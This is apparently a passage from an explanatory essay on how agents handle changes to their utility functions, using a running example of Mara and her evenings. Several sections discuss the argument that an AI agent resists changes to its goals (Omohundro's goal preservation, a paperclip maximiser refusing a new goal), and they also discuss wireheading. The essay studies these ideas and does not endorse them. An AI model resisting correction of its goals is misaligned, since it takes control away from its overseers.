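An agent can also mix extensions instead of choosing one. Armstrong suggests mixing them with diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose Mara has ten free evenings, and one extension values only the number she spends at the opera while the other values only the number she spends dancing. If she adds the two numbers, every division gives 10. If she adds their natural logarithms, five of each gives about 3.2, nine and one gives about 2.2, and ten and none gives minus infinity, so she should divide her evenings equally.

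This compromise depends on where the zero is set in each extension. If the first extension started from 100 instead of 0, the sum of the logarithms would be highest when she spent all ten evenings dancing. Her preferences between lotteries don't determine a zero, so she would need another way to decide what counts as getting nothing.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a different problem. Someone might want a high bank balance always, or only until some future date and a low one afterwards. After that date, the two extensions agree on nothing, so there is nothing to mix. Armstrong answered that an agent should ignore such reversals unless something in its past preferences points to them, and that his mixture was a placeholder, not a complete method. His answer is sensible for arbitrary dates, but it helps less with opera, which Mara thought might be worth 20 or −4, because her old preferences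 don't show which value would be the reversal.

### Values without complete worlds

De Blanc's machine has trouble because its utilities are attached to the states of one particular model. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that utilities don't have to be. He rejects what he calls reductive utility, the view that an agent's utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. On that view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a function that can detect beauty in a list of particle positions.

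Demski sketches an alternative using a theory by Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In this theory, the agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to propositions it can think about, such as "I go dancing on Friday". No proposition has to describe a whole world, and the utilities must satisfy only Jeffrey's averaging rule. Demski's own position relies more on logical induction, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that others can't too easily exploit through bets.

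He illustrates the difference with an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. To compute the utility of a complete world in which the agent never presses the button, a program would have to check infinitely many days. An agent with probabilities can calculate its expected utility without doing this. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, its expected utility falls to −6.

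If the heating machine values the proposition "the room is warm", it only has to judge how probable each quantum state makes that proposition. If a warm room is worth 1 and a cold one 0, a state that makes warmth 90 percent probable is worth 0.9, as it would be under de Blanc's translation.

Unlike that translation, Jeffrey and Bolker's theory lets an agent assign new values. Suppose half of all opera evenings are quiet, like reading a novel, and half are lively, like dancing. De Blanc's method would value them at 6 and 10, as if it made no difference that they were operas. Mara could instead value a quiet opera evening at 12 and a lively one at 16, which would make opera worth 14. The theory allows those numbers but doesn't supply them, and it doesn't require her to have any attitude to opera before she has the concept.

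In a critical review published with Demski's essay, the reviewer says that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers only "some hint of a solution" to ontological crises. A full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises the propositions' utilities as it learns. The reviewer also doubts that the button example generalises. If someone runs a randomly chosen program and presses the button only if the program halts, the probability of a press is uncomputable. Demski later commented that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that his points about propositions and computability were separate.

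### Whether an agent would resist a new goal

An agent that could extend its utility function might still refuse to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) recounts an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that any intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal that it continues to pursue. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. If the machine considers switching to thumbtacks, it will judge the switch by its current goal of making paperclips, so it will normally refuse.

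In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain note that an agent can judge a plan that would change its utility function by its present function or by the one it would have afterwards. The training would raise the utility of an opera for Mara from −2 to 20 and leave that of a novel at 6. Replacing a novel with an opera each Friday therefore loses 8 by her present function but gains 14 by her later one. They point out that an agent using its present function resists changes to it, while an agent using the later function would wirehead. It could give itself a function that is easy to satisfy, as Mara would by taking the pill that would make her value counting ceiling tiles.

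Whether an agent of the first kind would adopt a new goal depends on whether its present function covers the new outcome. A function can cover outcomes its author never had in mind. For example, a function that counts paperclips assigns an evening at the opera a value equal to the number of paperclips that result. An agent with this function has no reason to start wanting opera for its own sake, unless wanting it would lead to more paperclips. Likewise, if Mara's function gives opera a −2, she should refuse the training. If it gives opera a 20, she should go, but she would be acting on a value she already had, not adopting a new one.

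If her utility function covers only home, novels and dancing, she can't calculate whether a future with opera in it would be better or worse, so the argument for refusing doesn't apply. Any number for opera leaves her old preferences intact, so she can adopt one without giving up anything she was protecting. But she can't use the old function to decide whether opera is worth missing a dance for. If a designer filled the gap with a 0, she would resist opera, because each evening there would count as a loss of 10 compared with dancing.

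A chess program is in a similar position if its designers decide it should also play checkers. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk, uses this example to show why an agent with conflicting goals has to decide how to weigh them. Its values for chess positions don't determine how many games of checkers are worth one game of chess.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve even the goals it already has. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it holds, and once it has dropped the goal, it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page replied that the worrying agents are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and Gandhi would presumably have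 refused to become someone who was happy to murder.

Both sides can be right, depending on what the goal is about. Mara has a reason to protect her present standards if she wants next year's Fridays to go well by them, but not if she only wants each Friday to be good by the standards she has that day.

Skalse and Shovelain propose that an agent aim at a utility function it can't yet write down. They define this function as the limit of a sequence in which each function improves on the one before. For instance, successive versions might assign opera a utility of 8, 10, 11 and 11.5, halving the distance to 12 each time. The agent can then protect the limit as its aim while welcoming corrections to its current estimate.

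The sequence must have a limit, though, and it must be the right one. Skalse and Shovelain also warn that if the process gathers new evidence from the world, the agent may be able to influence the result. Mara's training could have this problem. If short comedies would lead her towards 20 and long tragedies towards 4, "the value she would eventually arrive at" doesn't yet refer to a single number.

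### Choosing new goals when the old ones lapse

Sometimes a new environment offers an agent little that its old utility function values. When XiXiDu's hunter-gatherer moves to a city with no large animals and no clan, his old function might assign 0 to every day available to him. By his old values, he would then lose nothing by taking up engine repair, but he would also have no reason to do it.

Addison (2025), in *La VIDA*, proposes a design for artificial agents that operate long enough for events to invalidate their goals and that get little guidance about new ones. The agent has a motivation system modelled on human motivation, and it selects goals that have high utility and fit its motivations. These motivations adjust gradually as it pursues goals and observes the results. In experiments, the agent achieved more useful goals on average with the motivation system than without it.

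Gershman's agent looks for goals with a high expected prediction error, while Addison's relies on motivations that outlast any particular goal. Addison's approach is a practical way to keep an agent usefully occupied. But if engine repair gets its score from its usefulness and the agent's existing motives, it is new only as a means to something the agent already valued. The experiments compare the average utility of the goals achieved, which requires a utility for each goal. They therefore can't show where an agent would get a utility for a goal whose value didn't follow from anything it already cared about.
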